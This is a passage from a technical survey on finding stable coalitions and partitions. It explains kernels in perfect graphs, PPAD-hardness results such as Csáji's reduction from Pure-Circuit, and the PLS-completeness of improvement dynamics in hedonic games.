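Deciding whether an arbitrary directed graph has a kernel is NP-complete, so the algorithm needs a special property of these graphs. If every two routes in a group share a link, all the routes in the group share a common link, because the tree has no cycles and the links are one-way. The player who owns this link has a favourite among the routes, and each of the other routes has an arrow to that favourite.

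The direction of the links matters here. If three two-way links a, b and c meet at a junction, the routes ab, bc and ac overlap in pairs but have no link common to all three. These routes are the coalitions of the three-player cycle, and their graph may have no kernel. If the links are one-way, each route through the junction needs one link in and one link out, so the three routes cannot all exist.

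The graph of overlaps is also perfect, which means that in every part of it, the number of colours needed to give neighbours different colours equals the size of the largest clique. Boros and Gurvich proved in 1996 that a kernel exists whenever the graph is perfect and every clique has a node that all its other nodes point to. The graph of every normal list has both properties, so it has a kernel. Aharoni and Holzman later gave a proof that uses Scarf's lemma, but neither proof gives an efficient way to find a kernel.

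Pass-Lanneau, Igarashi and Meunier (2018), in *Perfect graphs with polynomially computable kernels*, found such a method for several kinds of perfect graph. It divides the graph at a clique C whose removal would disconnect it. One side is a set B, chosen so that B and C together cannot be divided further in this way, and the other side is a set B′. A kernel can contain at most one node of C, since the nodes of a clique all have arrows between them. The algorithm then takes these steps:

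1. Find a kernel of the part consisting of B and C. If it contains a node of C, record that node, remove it from this part, and find another kernel. Repeat until a kernel contains no node of C.
2. Find a kernel K of the part consisting of B′ and the recorded nodes, dividing this part again if necessary.
3. If K contains a recorded node, combine K with the kernel from step 1 that contained the same node. Otherwise, combine it with the last kernel from step 1.

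In the example, ace and bc form a clique because they share player c. Removing them separates ce from ad and bd, so B contains only ce. In step 1, the algorithm finds a kernel of ace, bc and ce. Both {ace} and {ce} are possible, because ace and ce each have arrows from the other two nodes. If it finds {ace}, it records and removes ace. The only kernel of the remaining nodes, bc and ce, is {ce}, which contains no node of C.

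Step 2 uses ad, bd and the recorded node ace. The arrows lead from ace to ad and from ad to bd, so the kernel is {ace, bd}. The kernel contains ace, so step 3 combines it with {ace} to give {ace, bd}. If step 1 had found {ce} first, it would have recorded nothing. Step 2 would have given {bd}, and the result would have been {bd, ce}, with player a alone.

The combined set is always a kernel. Step 3 uses a kernel from step 1. Every node of B, and every node of C still present when the algorithm found this kernel, is in it or has an arrow to it. Any node of C that the algorithm had already removed is a recorded node, so it took part in step 2, as did every node of B′. Each of these nodes is therefore in K or has an arrow to K. Combining the two kernels creates no conflicts, because B and B′ have no arrows between them and the kernels agree on which node of C to include, if any.

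If C has k nodes, step 1 finds at most k + 1 kernels, and each division leaves a smaller graph for step 2. So the algorithm is fast if kernels are easy to find in the parts that cannot be divided. For subtree hypergraphs, each of these parts is a clique, so any node that all the others point to is a kernel. For network hypergraphs, each part is equivalent to a marriage problem in which a man and a woman may be able to pair up in several ways, and deferred acceptance finds a kernel.

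The earlier paper *Directed paths on a tree* (Durand de Gevigney, Meunier and colleagues, 2009) shows more directly how a tree of one-way links consists of many marriage problems, by treating every junction as a market between incoming and outgoing links. Its algorithm works from the leaves to the root, ruling out routes that cannot be part of a stable solution in the subtree below. It then works back from the root and chooses among the remaining routes with deferred acceptance at each junction. For a tree with n junctions and endpoints and p routes, this takes time proportional to at most n × p². The algorithm requires all the players shared by two routes to prefer the same one, so it does not apply to the example, where c and e disagree about ace and ce.

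Pass-Lanneau and colleagues found another efficient case under the same requirement. In terms of coalitions, it covers normal lists in which no coalition overlaps three others that are disjoint from one another. Each indivisible part of such a list either reduces to a marriage problem or has room for at most nine disjoint coalitions, few enough for the algorithm to test every possible choice.

### How the classes are related

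In a laminar hypergraph, any two coalitions are disjoint or nested, like the teams and departments of a firm. Biró and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for these hypergraphs that works even if players can belong to several coalitions at once. Laminar hypergraphs are also subpath hypergraphs, which means the players can be lined up so that the members of every coalition are consecutive.

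The table goes roughly from the most restricted classes to the most general. Each class is contained in those named in the third column.

| Class | Listed coalitions | Contained in | Finding a core stable partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminar | disjoint or nested | subpath | polynomial |
| Subpath | consecutive players on a line | arborescence | polynomial |
| Arborescence | routes away from a root | network, subtree | polynomial, also with Scarf's procedure |
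| Marriage problem | pairs from two sides | network | polynomial, also with Scarf's procedure |
| Subtree | connected groups in a tree | normal | polynomial |
| Network | routes along one-way links in a tree | unimodular | polynomial |
| Unimodular | all square subdeterminants 0, 1 or −1 | normal | PPAD-complete |
| Normal | all corners consist of 0s and 1s | | PPAD-hard |

Network hypergraphs and subtree hypergraphs overlap, but neither class contains the other. The five-player example is a network hypergraph but not a subtree hypergraph. The coalitions 012, 023 and 013 form a subtree hypergraph because each is connected in a star centred at 0, but they are not unimodular and so do not form a network hypergraph. Chandrasekaran and Kalathur left open whether Scarf's own procedure can be fast on network hypergraphs, and whether an efficient algorithm exists for all unimodular hypergraphs.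 Csáji answered the second question a few months later with the PPAD-completeness result in the table.

Finding the best core stable partition is much harder than finding one. Suppose the list contains 12, 34 and 1234. Players 1 and 4 prefer the large coalition, and players 2 and 3 prefer their pairs. Then {1234} is stable because each pair has a member who prefers 1234, and {12, 34} is stable because players 2 and 3 prefer their pairs to 1234. If each coalition has a value, these two partitions are easy to compare, but longer lists can have many such choices that affect one another. Biró and colleagues proved that finding a core stable partition with the highest total value is NP-hard, even for laminar hypergraphs.

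In the marriage problem, a linear program can find the best stable matching because its corners are exactly the stable matchings. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that the natural extension of this program has fractional corners for some arborescence hypergraphs. The NP-hardness result implies that, unless P equals NP, no other linear program that can be built in polynomial time will find the best stable matching for all arborescence hypergraphs.

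## Guaranteed stable partitions that are PPAD-hard to find

Every unimodular list of coalitions has a core stable partition, and it is easy to check whether a given partition is core stable. Finding one can therefore be NP-hard only if NP equals coNP, as the first section explained. In *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason researchers look for other evidence that such problems are hard.

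### The end of a line

The standard problem in PPAD is End-of-Line. We can picture it as a building with a vast number of rooms connected by one-way doors. Each room has at most one door in and one door out, and room 0 has a door out but none in. Someone who walks from room 0 can never return to an earlier room, because room 0 has no door in and every other room on the path has only the one already used. The walk must therefore end in a room with no door out. The doors are specified only by two short programs, which compute the numbers of the next and previous rooms. The task is to find any room except room 0 that has exactly one door.

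The formal definition in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) represents room numbers as strings of r bits. The input consists of two Boolean circuits, S for the next room and P for the previous one, with P(0ʳ) = 0ʳ ≠ S(0ʳ). A door leads from x to a different room y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. A solution is a string v with P(S(v)) ≠ v, or a string v other than 0ʳ with S(P(v)) ≠ v.

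With three bits, for example, the circuits could describe the line 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, the line 010 → 111, and two rooms, 001 and 100, that lead to each other. The solutions are 110, 010 and 111. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ rooms. Following a line through all of them at a billion rooms per second would take about 40 trillion years.

PPAD contains the search problems that reduce to End-of-Line. A reduction must translate each input into a pair of circuits and translate any solution back. Scarf's procedure almost provides such a reduction, because it follows a path of set pairs that has to end. However, its exchanges are reversible, so they do not determine which of two neighbouring pairs comes next. Kintali (2008), in *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems*, completed the reduction with Todd's rule for giving such paths a direction. If the list is unimodular or normal,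 the path ends at a core stable partition, so finding one is in PPAD.

### What PPAD-hardness is evidence for

PPAD includes finding a Nash equilibrium and approximating a fixed point of a continuous function, two problems that researchers have long tried and failed to solve in polynomial time. A PPAD-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless PPAD is in FP, the class of search problems solvable in polynomial time. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of intractability than NP-hardness, because P = NP would put all of PPAD in FP, but nobody knows whether PPAD being in FP would imply P = NP.

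Cryptography provides separate evidence that PPAD is hard. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) surveys results that derive this hardness from standard assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain lattice problems. Many of these results turn a long computation into a line. Each position on the line holds one stage of the computation, and a procedure can check that the stage is correct. Finding the end of the line quickly would then give the result without going through the stages one by one.

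Fleming and colleagues proved that PPAD is hard on average in the random oracle model, where everyone can query the same random function. An algorithm that makes polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of solving their instances. The proof needs no unproven assumption, but real programs must replace the random function with a computable one, and problems that are hard in the model do not always stay hard after this change.

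### Fractional stable matchings

The earliest hardness results for stable coalitions concern fractional solutions, in which players divide their time. Kintali and colleagues started from a simple game about bloggers. Each blogger fills a blog with original posts and copies of other people's, and ranks all the bloggers, including himself, as sources. Nobody can copy more from a blogger than that blogger has written. In an equilibrium, no blogger can replace material from one source with material from a source he likes better.

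Suppose blogger 1 likes blogger 2's posts best and his own second. If 2 writes a fraction x of his own blog himself, then 1 copies all of those posts and writes the remaining 1 − x of his blog himself. If 2 feels the same way about 3's posts, and 3 about 1's, the only equilibrium is for each to write half his blog, just as the players in the three-player cycle spend half their time in each of their two pairs.

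The example also shows that preferences can encode arithmetic, since blogger 1 computes 1 − x. In a related problem about fractional kernels, Kintali built a group of nodes that halves a number u. It contains a ring of five nodes in which each pair of neighbours has weights that sum to u. Because five is odd, every weight must equal u/2. Other groups add, subtract and compare numbers, and together they can simulate a continuous function whose fixed points are PPAD-hard to find.

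Kintali and colleagues translated the blogger game into fractional stable matching, among other problems. They also proved that finding a point in the core of a balanced game, the kind for which Scarf proved his lemma, is PPAD-complete. Their proof produces lists in which a player can belong to five coalitions. *On the Complexity of Stable Fractional Hypergraph Matching* (Ishizuka and Kamiyama, 2018) reduced this number to three by replacing each player with a chain of copies, one for each of his coalitions. Coalitions that pair successive copies carry forward the time he has already spent in better coalitions.

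Ishizuka and Kamiyama gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where no player belongs to more than two coalitions. It draws an arrow from one coalition to another if a shared member prefers the second. It then repeatedly gives weight 1 to a coalition with no outgoing arrow and deletes the coalitions that point to it. Once every remaining coalition has an outgoing arrow, it gives each of them weight ½. The result is stable because each of these coalitions has a member who spends the other half of his time in a coalition he prefers.

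Csáji later proved in *On the complexity of stable hypergraph matching* that finding a fractional solution is PPAD-complete for families of a man, a woman and a dog. It follows, according to the abstract of a 2022 talk at the Egerváry Szeminárium, that the problem is PPAD-complete even if each coalition has at most three members and each player belongs to at most three coalitions.

### Hardness without fractions

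These results did not settle the question for unimodular lists, because the proofs use lists that may have no stable partition and represent numbers with fractional weights. On a unimodular list, Scarf's procedure ends with every weight equal to 0 or 1, so an easier method might have existed.

Csáji proved that finding a core stable partition is PPAD-complete for unimodular lists, even if coalitions have at most three members, each player belongs to at most three coalitions, and any two coalitions share at most one player. Lowering either limit of three to two makes the problem easy. If coalitions have at most two members, Irving's algorithm finds a stable matching whenever one exists. If each player belongs to at most two coalitions, Ishizuka and Kamiyama's algorithm finds a fractional stable matching. On a unimodular list, this matching is an average of core stable partitions, and linear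 programming can extract one of them.

Unimodular lists are also normal, so the problem is PPAD-complete for normal lists too. Chandrasekaran and Kalathur had pointed out that a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a list is normal. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from having to assume, without checking, that the input is normal.

The theorem also settles how hard it is to find kernels in perfect graphs, a question open since Boros and Gurvich proved in 1996 that these kernels exist. When any two coalitions share at most one player, only one arrow connects each overlapping pair, pointing to the coalition the shared player prefers. Csáji showed that the resulting graphs are perfect and have no clique of four nodes, and that in every clique, one node receives arrows from all the others. Finding a kernel is therefore PPAD-hard even for these graphs. If the input also lists all the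 maximal cliques, the problem is PPAD-complete. The list matters because Scarf's lemma uses one row for each maximal clique, and a large graph can have exponentially many.

### Circuits that feed back into themselves

Csáji's proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a problem that does not require arithmetic. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, introduced it and proved that it is PPAD-complete. The input is a circuit that may contain cycles, and the task is to give each node the value 0, 1 or ⊥ so that every gate's conditions hold. The values 0 and 1 are pure, and ⊥ carries no information. Each node is the output of exactly one gate, and two kinds of gate are enough:

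| Gate | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| NOR | both 0 | 1 |
| NOR | at least one 1 | 0 |
| NOR | any other combination | anything |
| PURIFY | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| PURIFY | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| PURIFY | ⊥ | at least one of the two outputs is pure |

For example, suppose a PURIFY gate reads x and outputs y and z, while a NOR gate reads y and z and outputs x. If x is 0, PURIFY makes y and z both 0, so NOR makes x 1, a contradiction. If x is 1, PURIFY makes y and z both 1, so NOR makes x 0, also a contradiction. So x must be ⊥. PURIFY then requires at least one of y and z to be pure. Neither can be 1, because NOR would make x 0, and they cannot both be 0, because NOR would make x 1. So one of them is 0 and the other is ⊥.

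Without PURIFY gates, setting every node to ⊥ would always be a solution. Deligkas and colleagues also showed that the problem becomes easy if a NOR gate with inputs 1 and ⊥ doesn't have to output 0. Their hardness proof builds a circuit that stores a point of a large grid in its nodes. A tree of PURIFY gates makes many copies of these nodes, and at most one copy of each node is ⊥. The circuit uses the copies to compute labels for nearby points and feeds the results back into the original nodes. All the gates' conditions can hold only if the nearby points have a certain combination of labels, and finding such points is PPAD-hard.

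### Students at home and away

Csáji first treats University Dual Admission, because it is easier to see how stable coalitions can simulate such a circuit when some players can belong to several coalitions at once. Biró and colleagues based this problem on Hungarian programmes that combine a degree with an internship. Each student ranks programmes, and each programme belongs to one university. Universities and programmes have limited places and rank the students, possibly in different orders. An assignment is unstable if a student prefers another programme and both that programme and its university would accept the student. Each accepts a student if it has a free place or prefers the student to someone it has now. A university also accepts students who move between its own programmes.

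In the simulation, three students represent each node of the circuit. Their first choice is a home programme in the part of the construction for the gate that outputs the node. Their second choice is an input programme in the part for the gate that reads it. The node's value is 0 if all three students are at home, 1 if all three are away, and ⊥ otherwise. A student who cannot stay at home always gets a place at the input programme. The number of students who arrive at a gate is therefore the number who are away from home among those who represent its inputs. (If several gates read the same node, additional PURIFY gates first make copies of it.)

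A PURIFY gate with input x and outputs y and z uses one university with seven places. The university has nine programmes with one place each: the input programmes of the three x-students and the home programmes of the y-students and z-students. Four reserve students can each go to only one programme, the home programme of y₁, y₂, z₁ or z₂. These programmes prefer their own student to the reserve, but the university ranks the x-students first, then the reserves, then z₃, z₂, z₁, y₃, y₂ and y₁.

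Suppose that a of the x-students arrive and t of the six output students are away. The university turns output students away from the bottom of its ranking, so the first to leave is y₁ and the last is z₃. When a student with a reserve leaves, the reserve takes the place. The university cannot refuse, because it ranks at most six students above any reserve and has seven places. If rₜ is the number of reserves who have moved in, the university has a + (6 − t) + rₜ students:

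| Output students away, t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still at home, 6 − t | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reserves, rₜ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total without arrivals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The total including arrivals cannot exceed 7. If any output student is away, it must be exactly 7, because otherwise that student could return home. Each number of arrivals therefore allows only a few values of t:

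| Arrivals, a | Possible t | Value of y | Value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 or ⊥ | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 4 or 5 | 1 | 0 or ⊥ |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

These are the conditions of a PURIFY gate. When a second x-student arrives, the university must turn away y₃ as well as y₁ and y₂ to make room, because reserves take the places of y₁ and y₂. As a result, y becomes 1.

The NOR gate uses two universities, the first of which has nine places. Seven dummy students each apply to one of its programmes, and three of these programmes are also the first choice of three reserves. The programmes prefer the dummies, but the university prefers the reserves. If at most one input student arrives, all seven dummies fit, and the reserves go to the second university, which has three places and prefers them to the output students. All three output students are then away, so the output is 1.

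If three or more input students arrive, the first university does not have room for all the dummies. When it turns away the three dummies whose programmes the reserves want, the reserves take their places, so it must turn away others too. All three reserves end up at this university, the output students stay at home, and the output is 0.

For the circuit with one gate of each kind, this construction has 23 students. If all the x-students were at home, the y-students and z-students would be too, and the NOR gate would require all the x-students to be away. If two or three x-students were away, all three y-students would arrive at the NOR gate, which would require every x-student to be at home. So exactly one x-student is away, and all the z-students are at home. Exactly two y-students must be away, because with fewer than two arrivals the NOR gate would require all three x-students to be away.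 Every stable assignment therefore represents the solution x = ⊥, y = ⊥, z = 0.

This reduction proves that finding a stable assignment is PPAD-complete even when each university has at most nine places, each programme has one place and at most two applicants, and each student applies to at most two programmes.

### Why capacities matter

The coalitions in this problem each consist of a student, a university and a programme, and together they form a network hypergraph. In the corresponding tree, links run from each student to a central junction, from the junction to each university, and from each university to its programmes. Each application is a path of three links.

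If every player can belong to only one coalition, Chandrasekaran and Kalathur's algorithm finds a stable partition for any network hypergraph in polynomial time. For University Dual Admission with one place at each university, Biró and colleagues had already found a simpler algorithm. They also gave one that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of universities, but left the general case open. Csáji showed that finding a stable partition for network hypergraphs is hard when players can belong to up to nine coalitions. The smallest capacity that makes University Dual Admission hard is unknown.

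### One coalition per player

When each player can belong to only one coalition, a university cannot count arrivals, so the reduction for unimodular lists uses a different encoding. Two students represent each node, one for its value and one for the opposite value. The node is 1 if only the first student is away from home, 0 if only the second is, and ⊥ if both or neither are.

Small groups of coalitions then carry out logical operations. For example, let {s₁, s₂, y} be the home coalition of a student y, and suppose s₁ prefers {a₁, s₁} and s₂ prefers {a₂, s₂}. If a₁ or a₂ is away from home and available, s₁ or s₂ leaves, and y loses the home coalition. So y is away exactly when a₁ or a₂ is. A similar group represents "and". A NOR gate needs one group of each kind, since the output is 1 when both inputs are 0, and 0 when either input is 1.

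The PURIFY gate is harder because it must turn the ambiguous code into a pure value for at least one output. Csáji uses two copies of a marriage market with two men and two women, each of which has two stable matchings. An output student is away from home in the matching that is best for the men and at home in the one that is best for the women. A man from one market can also pair with a man from the other, and both would prefer this to their partners in the matchings that are best for the women. The two markets therefore cannot both end up in those matchings, so at least one output student is away even if both input students are at home. A second version with the roles reversed handles the case where both input students are away.

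The remaining step is to show that the resulting list is unimodular. The proof uses a graph whose nodes are the players and coalitions, with a line from each player to each of his coalitions. Csáji uses a theorem by Camion to show that, when both limits are three, the list is unimodular if every cycle without shortcuts in this graph has a length divisible by four. The three-player cycle does not meet this condition, because going from a to ab, b, bc, c, ac and back to a takes six steps.

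A large list has too many cycles to check one by one, but Csáji found a condition on the paths through each small group that guarantees every cycle in the whole list has the right length. A group that reverses a single value violates this condition, so each node has a second student for the opposite value, and exchanging the two students' roles reverses the value.

The theorem leaves a narrow gap between easy and hard lists. Seymour proved that every unimodular table can be built from network tables, their transposes, and one exceptional table. Finding a stable partition is easy for lists from network tables but hard for unimodular lists in general, unless PPAD is in FP. It is not known whether the problem is easy for lists from transposed network tables.

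### Couples and adjusted capacities

University Dual Admission can also represent couples who apply jointly for hospital posts. Each student corresponds to a couple, each university to a hospital for the first partner, and each programme to a hospital for the second. Each of the second partner's hospitals can be paired with only one of the first partner's. This restriction guarantees a stable matching, which couples in general do not always have. Csáji's reduction shows that finding one is still PPAD-complete, even if each couple ranks at most two pairs of posts.

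A stable matching may not exist when couples apply to hospitals together. Nguyen and Vohra proved that one can always be made possible by changing each hospital's capacity by at most two places, with the total number of places increasing by at most four. Their method starts with a fractional stable solution, which is PPAD-hard to find, and rounds it to whole numbers. A different method might have avoided the fractional solution.

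Csáji proved that finding suitable capacities together with a stable matching is PPAD-hard, whatever method is used. The proof replaces each student in the earlier construction with a block of identical copies and increases the capacities accordingly. If each hospital's capacity may change by two places, each block has 48 copies and the largest hospital has 432 places. Small changes in capacity then affect too few students in each block to turn a 0 into a 1. With larger blocks, the same argument works for any fixed permitted change.

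### Exchanging data

The same kind of hardness appears in a model where players exchange data instead of forming separate groups. In *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*, Song, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) study organisations that train machine-learning models on one another's data. Each organisation chooses what fraction of its data to share with each of the others. Its utility is its payoff from the data it receives minus the cost of sharing its own. An exchange is core stable if no group of organisations could all do better by exchanging data only among themselves.

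Song and colleagues proved that a core stable exchange always exists if payoffs are concave (further data brings diminishing benefits) and costs are convex (the marginal cost of sharing never falls). If either condition fails, a core stable exchange may not exist, and without these conditions, deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

When both conditions hold, finding a core stable exchange is PPAD-hard, even if only groups of a fixed maximum size can block. The proof reduces from the approximate version of fractional stable matching, which Ishizuka and Kamiyama had shown to be PPAD-complete. Each player and each coalition has its own organisation. The amount of data a player's organisation exchanges with a coalition's organisation represents the time the player spends in that coalition. The penalty for sharing more than one unit in total is so large that no player can exceed their available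 time by more than a tiny amount. Intermediary organisations ensure that all members of a coalition exchange almost the same amount with it.

These results concern the worst case. When Song and colleagues tested a version of Scarf's procedure on simulated exchanges in which organisations pool samples to estimate averages, the number of steps grew only linearly with the number of organisations.

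## Improving a partition step by step

Another way to prove that a stable partition exists is to find a potential function, a number that rises with every move the players might make. There are only finitely many partitions, so the number cannot rise forever, and the moves must end at a partition that nobody wants to leave. The proof also gives an algorithm, which starts from any partition and lets players move until they stop. But the algorithm may be slow if the potential can rise many times in small steps.

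### Total utility in symmetric games

In additively separable games with symmetric values, total utility is a potential function for moves by single players. Suppose player i leaves coalition S to join coalition T, and let v(i, j) be his value for player j. His own utility changes by

g = Σ v(i, j) over all j in T − Σ v(i, j) over all other j in S.

Each member j of T gains v(j, i), and each player j left in S loses v(j, i). Since v(j, i) = v(i, j), these changes also add up to g. Total utility therefore rises by 2g, which is positive whenever i wants to move. Bogomolnaia and Jackson used this argument to show that these games always have a Nash stable partition, which is also individually stable.

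A partition with the highest possible total is Nash stable, but *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2010) showed that finding one is NP-hard. For Nash stability, it is enough that no single move raises the total.

The six-player symmetric game with an empty core shows the difference between single players and groups. Its pairs have values of 6 (12, 34 and 56), 5 (16, 23 and 45), 4 (13, 15 and 35) and −33 (all others). Starting with everyone alone, three moves lead to a Nash stable partition:

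| Move | Mover's gain | Partition | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 0 |
| 1 joins 2 | 6 | {12, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 12 |
| 4 joins 3 | 6 | {12, 34, 5, 6} | 24 |
| 5 joins 3 and 4 | 9 | {12, 345, 6} | 42 |

In the partition {12, 345, 6}, player 6 would like to be with 1 or 5, but both are with someone he cannot stand. If players 1, 5 and 6 leave together, they gain 3, 1 and 11, while players 2, 3 and 4 lose 6, 4 and 5, so total utility stays at 42. Then 123 blocks, and after that 345 blocks, which restores the original partition. Total utility is not a potential for group moves, because the players left behind can lose as much as the group gains.

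### Why the climb can be long

If all values are whole numbers, each move raises the total by at least 2. Let W be the sum of the absolute values over all pairs of players. The total always lies between −2W and 2W, so the players stop after at most 2W moves. If friends are worth 1 and enemies −1, this bound is at most n(n − 1), or 870 moves for 30 players. But a 20-digit value takes up little space in the input and can add almost 10²⁰ to W, so with large values the bound is exponential in the length of the input.

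Gairing and Savani (2015) proved in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* that finding a Nash stable partition in these games is PLS-complete, so a cleverer method than letting players move is unlikely to help much. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also give one for simple stochastic games, which are two-player games of chance that researchers had long tried to solve in polynomial time.

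The proof starts from a game with exactly two parties, in which each player wants to be in the party whose members are worth more to him. If all values are negative, a stable outcome is a local maximum cut, a division of a weighted graph into two sides where moving any one vertex to the other side doesn't increase the total weight of the edges between them. Suppose a and b dislike each other by 3, b and c by 2, and a and c by 1. If b is in one party and a and c are in the other, nobody wants to switch. Schäffer and Yannakakis had proved that finding a local maximum cut is PLS-complete.

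In a hedonic game, players who all dislike one another can stay alone, so the reduction must force them into two coalitions. One way is to add two players, s and t, whose value for each other is so negative that they can never be together. Both have the same large positive value with every original player, so in a Nash stable partition each original player is with s or t. He gets the same amount from either, so the original values alone determine which one he chooses.

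This method does not work for individual stability, because an individually stable partition is easy to find when at most two coalitions are allowed. Gairing and Savani first proved that the two-party game remains PLS-complete if each player has at most one enemy. They translated such games into hedonic games with more coalitions to show that finding an individually stable partition is PLS-complete.

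They also considered other rules for who must consent to a move. In the table, members agree "on balance" if their values for the player add up to at least 0 when he joins, or at most 0 when he leaves.

| Consent to join | Consent to leave | Finding a stable partition |
|---|---|---|
| not needed | not needed | PLS-complete (Nash stability) |
| every member | not needed | PLS-complete (individual stability) |
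| a fixed share of members | not needed | PLS-complete |
| on balance | on balance | PLS-complete |
| every member | on balance | polynomial |
| majority | majority | polynomial |
| any of these rules, or none | every member | polynomial |
| not needed | a fixed share of members | left open, but PLS-complete with a limit on the number of coalitions |

The problem becomes simple when every member of a coalition can veto a departure. The procedure starts with every player alone. A player gains by joining a coalition only if he has a friend there. Friendship is mutual, so the two friends will veto each other's departure, and each player therefore moves at most once.

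With majority votes, the potential is instead the number of friendly pairs within coalitions minus the number of hostile pairs. Each moving player leaves a coalition where most of the members who are not indifferent to him are enemies, and joins one where most are friends. Each move therefore raises the potential by at least 1, however large the values are, so there are at most n(n − 1) moves.

### Moves without symmetry

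When players' values for each other aren't symmetric, moves by single players may never end. Suppose player 1 likes player 2, and player 2 dislikes player 1 equally. Player 1 joins player 2, player 2 leaves, and player 1 follows. Total utility stays at 0, and no Nash stable partition exists. For additively separable games in general, deciding whether a Nash stable or individually stable partition exists is NP-complete.

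It is also hard to predict where the moves will lead from a particular partition. In *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, Zech and Bullinger (2025) proved that deciding whether some sequence of moves reaches a stable partition is NP-hard, and that deciding whether every sequence ends is coNP-hard. Their theorem covers Nash stability, individual stability and voting rules with any thresholds, unless both coalitions must agree unanimously.

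The proof can use any game without a stable partition as a building block. Zech and Bullinger add players who could make this game stable by joining its coalitions, but who are initially kept in other coalitions. The added players can leave those coalitions only if other players' moves select triples that form an exact cover. If no exact cover exists, the players in the original game keep changing coalitions forever.

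### When both coalitions can veto a move

As the first section explained, moves that both coalitions accept never lead back to an earlier partition, so a contractually individually stable partition always exists. But this argument gives no polynomial bound on the number of moves.

Zech and Bullinger found that the number of moves can be exponential in additively separable games, even if everyone starts alone. Yet a short sequence of moves to the same partition always exists. Each coalition in the final partition has exactly one member who never moved. All other players can skip all but their last move and go directly from being alone to their final coalition. With n players and k final coalitions, this takes n − k moves.

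These moves are still allowed. Nobody can veto the departure of a player who is alone, and everyone in the coalition he joins was also there in the original sequence. Some of the original members may be missing, but he cannot have liked them, because he would have vetoed their later departure. However, we find this shortcut only after following the long route.

Aziz and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the six-player game, described a polynomial-time algorithm that does not follow the players' moves. It lets one player at a time form a coalition or join an existing one. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, found that it can produce an unstable partition, and corrected it. The corrected algorithm keeps a list of deciders for each coalition and works as follows:

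1. Choose any player who does not yet have a coalition.
2. Calculate what he would get by starting a new coalition with all the remaining players he likes.
3. For each existing coalition whose deciders do not dislike him, calculate what he would get by joining it. He may bring all the remaining players he likes, except those whom a decider dislikes.
4. Carry out the option he likes best, and make him a decider of that coalition. The players he brings are helpers.
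5. Repeat until everyone has a coalition.

Bullinger and colleagues give this example with four players:

| Player | Values for the others |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 for 2 and 4, 0 for 3 |
| 2 | 0 for everyone |
| 3 | 3 for 1, 2 for 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 1 for 2, 0 for 1 and 3 |

Suppose the algorithm chooses players 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Players 1 and 2 like nobody, so each starts a coalition alone. Player 3 then has three options:

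- A new coalition with player 4 gives him 2.
- Joining player 1 gives him 3. He cannot bring player 4, whom player 1 dislikes.
- Joining player 2 and bringing player 4 gives him 2 + 2 = 4.

Player 3 chooses the last option, and the output is {1, 234}. The original algorithm did not consider the players he could bring to an existing coalition, so it put him with player 1. Player 4 then joined player 2, which gave {13, 24}. But player 3 would rather join players 2 and 4, and none of the other three players objects.

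In the corrected version, helpers cannot leave their coalition, because a decider who likes them would veto the move. Deciders do not gain by moving either. Suppose a decider wants to join another coalition whose deciders do not dislike him. When he made his choice, he could have joined the part of that coalition that already existed and brought along every later member he liked. The coalition he chose was at least as good for him, and nobody he dislikes has joined it since.

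The algorithm may leave a player worse off than he would be alone. If player 1 likes player 2, who dislikes him, it may put them together, and player 1 then vetoes player 2's departure. Starting with everyone alone and making only moves accepted by both the coalition a player leaves and the one he joins avoids this, because no move leaves anyone worse off than alone. Zech and Bullinger left open whether an efficient algorithm can always find a contractually individually stable partition in which nobody is worse off than alone. They gave one for games in which few players like someone who is indifferent to them.

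### Limits on coalition size

The corrected algorithm also works when coalitions are limited to at most μ members. Each player then brings only as many of his favourites as there is room for. Bullinger and colleagues showed that size limits do not make problems for the other stability notions much easier. Deciding whether a Nash stable or individually stable partition exists is NP-complete for every limit μ ≥ 2. If only the coalition a player leaves can veto his move, the problem is easy for μ = 2 but NP-complete for μ ≥ 3.

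With a minimum group size, there may be no valid partition. Eight students, for example, cannot form project groups of five to seven. Even when a valid partition exists, there may be no stable one. Suppose four students must form groups of two or three, and the only friendships are between student 1 and each of the others. They can only split into two pairs. Either student in the pair without student 1 wants to join student 1's pair, and nobody objects, although the move would leave the other student alone.

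If students may leave only when the remaining group is still large enough, a contractually individually stable partition exists whenever the size limits can be met. If values are also symmetric, a Nash stable partition exists too, by the total utility argument. Bullinger and colleagues gave polynomial-time algorithms for finding a contractually individually stable partition under this rule when no value is 0 or when no value is negative. They left the general case open.

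### Refining preferences to reach Pareto optimality

Even in a contractually individually stable partition, several players might benefit from moving at once without hurting anyone. A Pareto optimal partition allows no such improvement. *Pareto Optimality in Coalition Formation* (Aziz, Brandt and Harrenstein, 2013) introduced the Preference Refinement Algorithm, which finds a Pareto optimal partition where every player is at least as well off as they would be alone.

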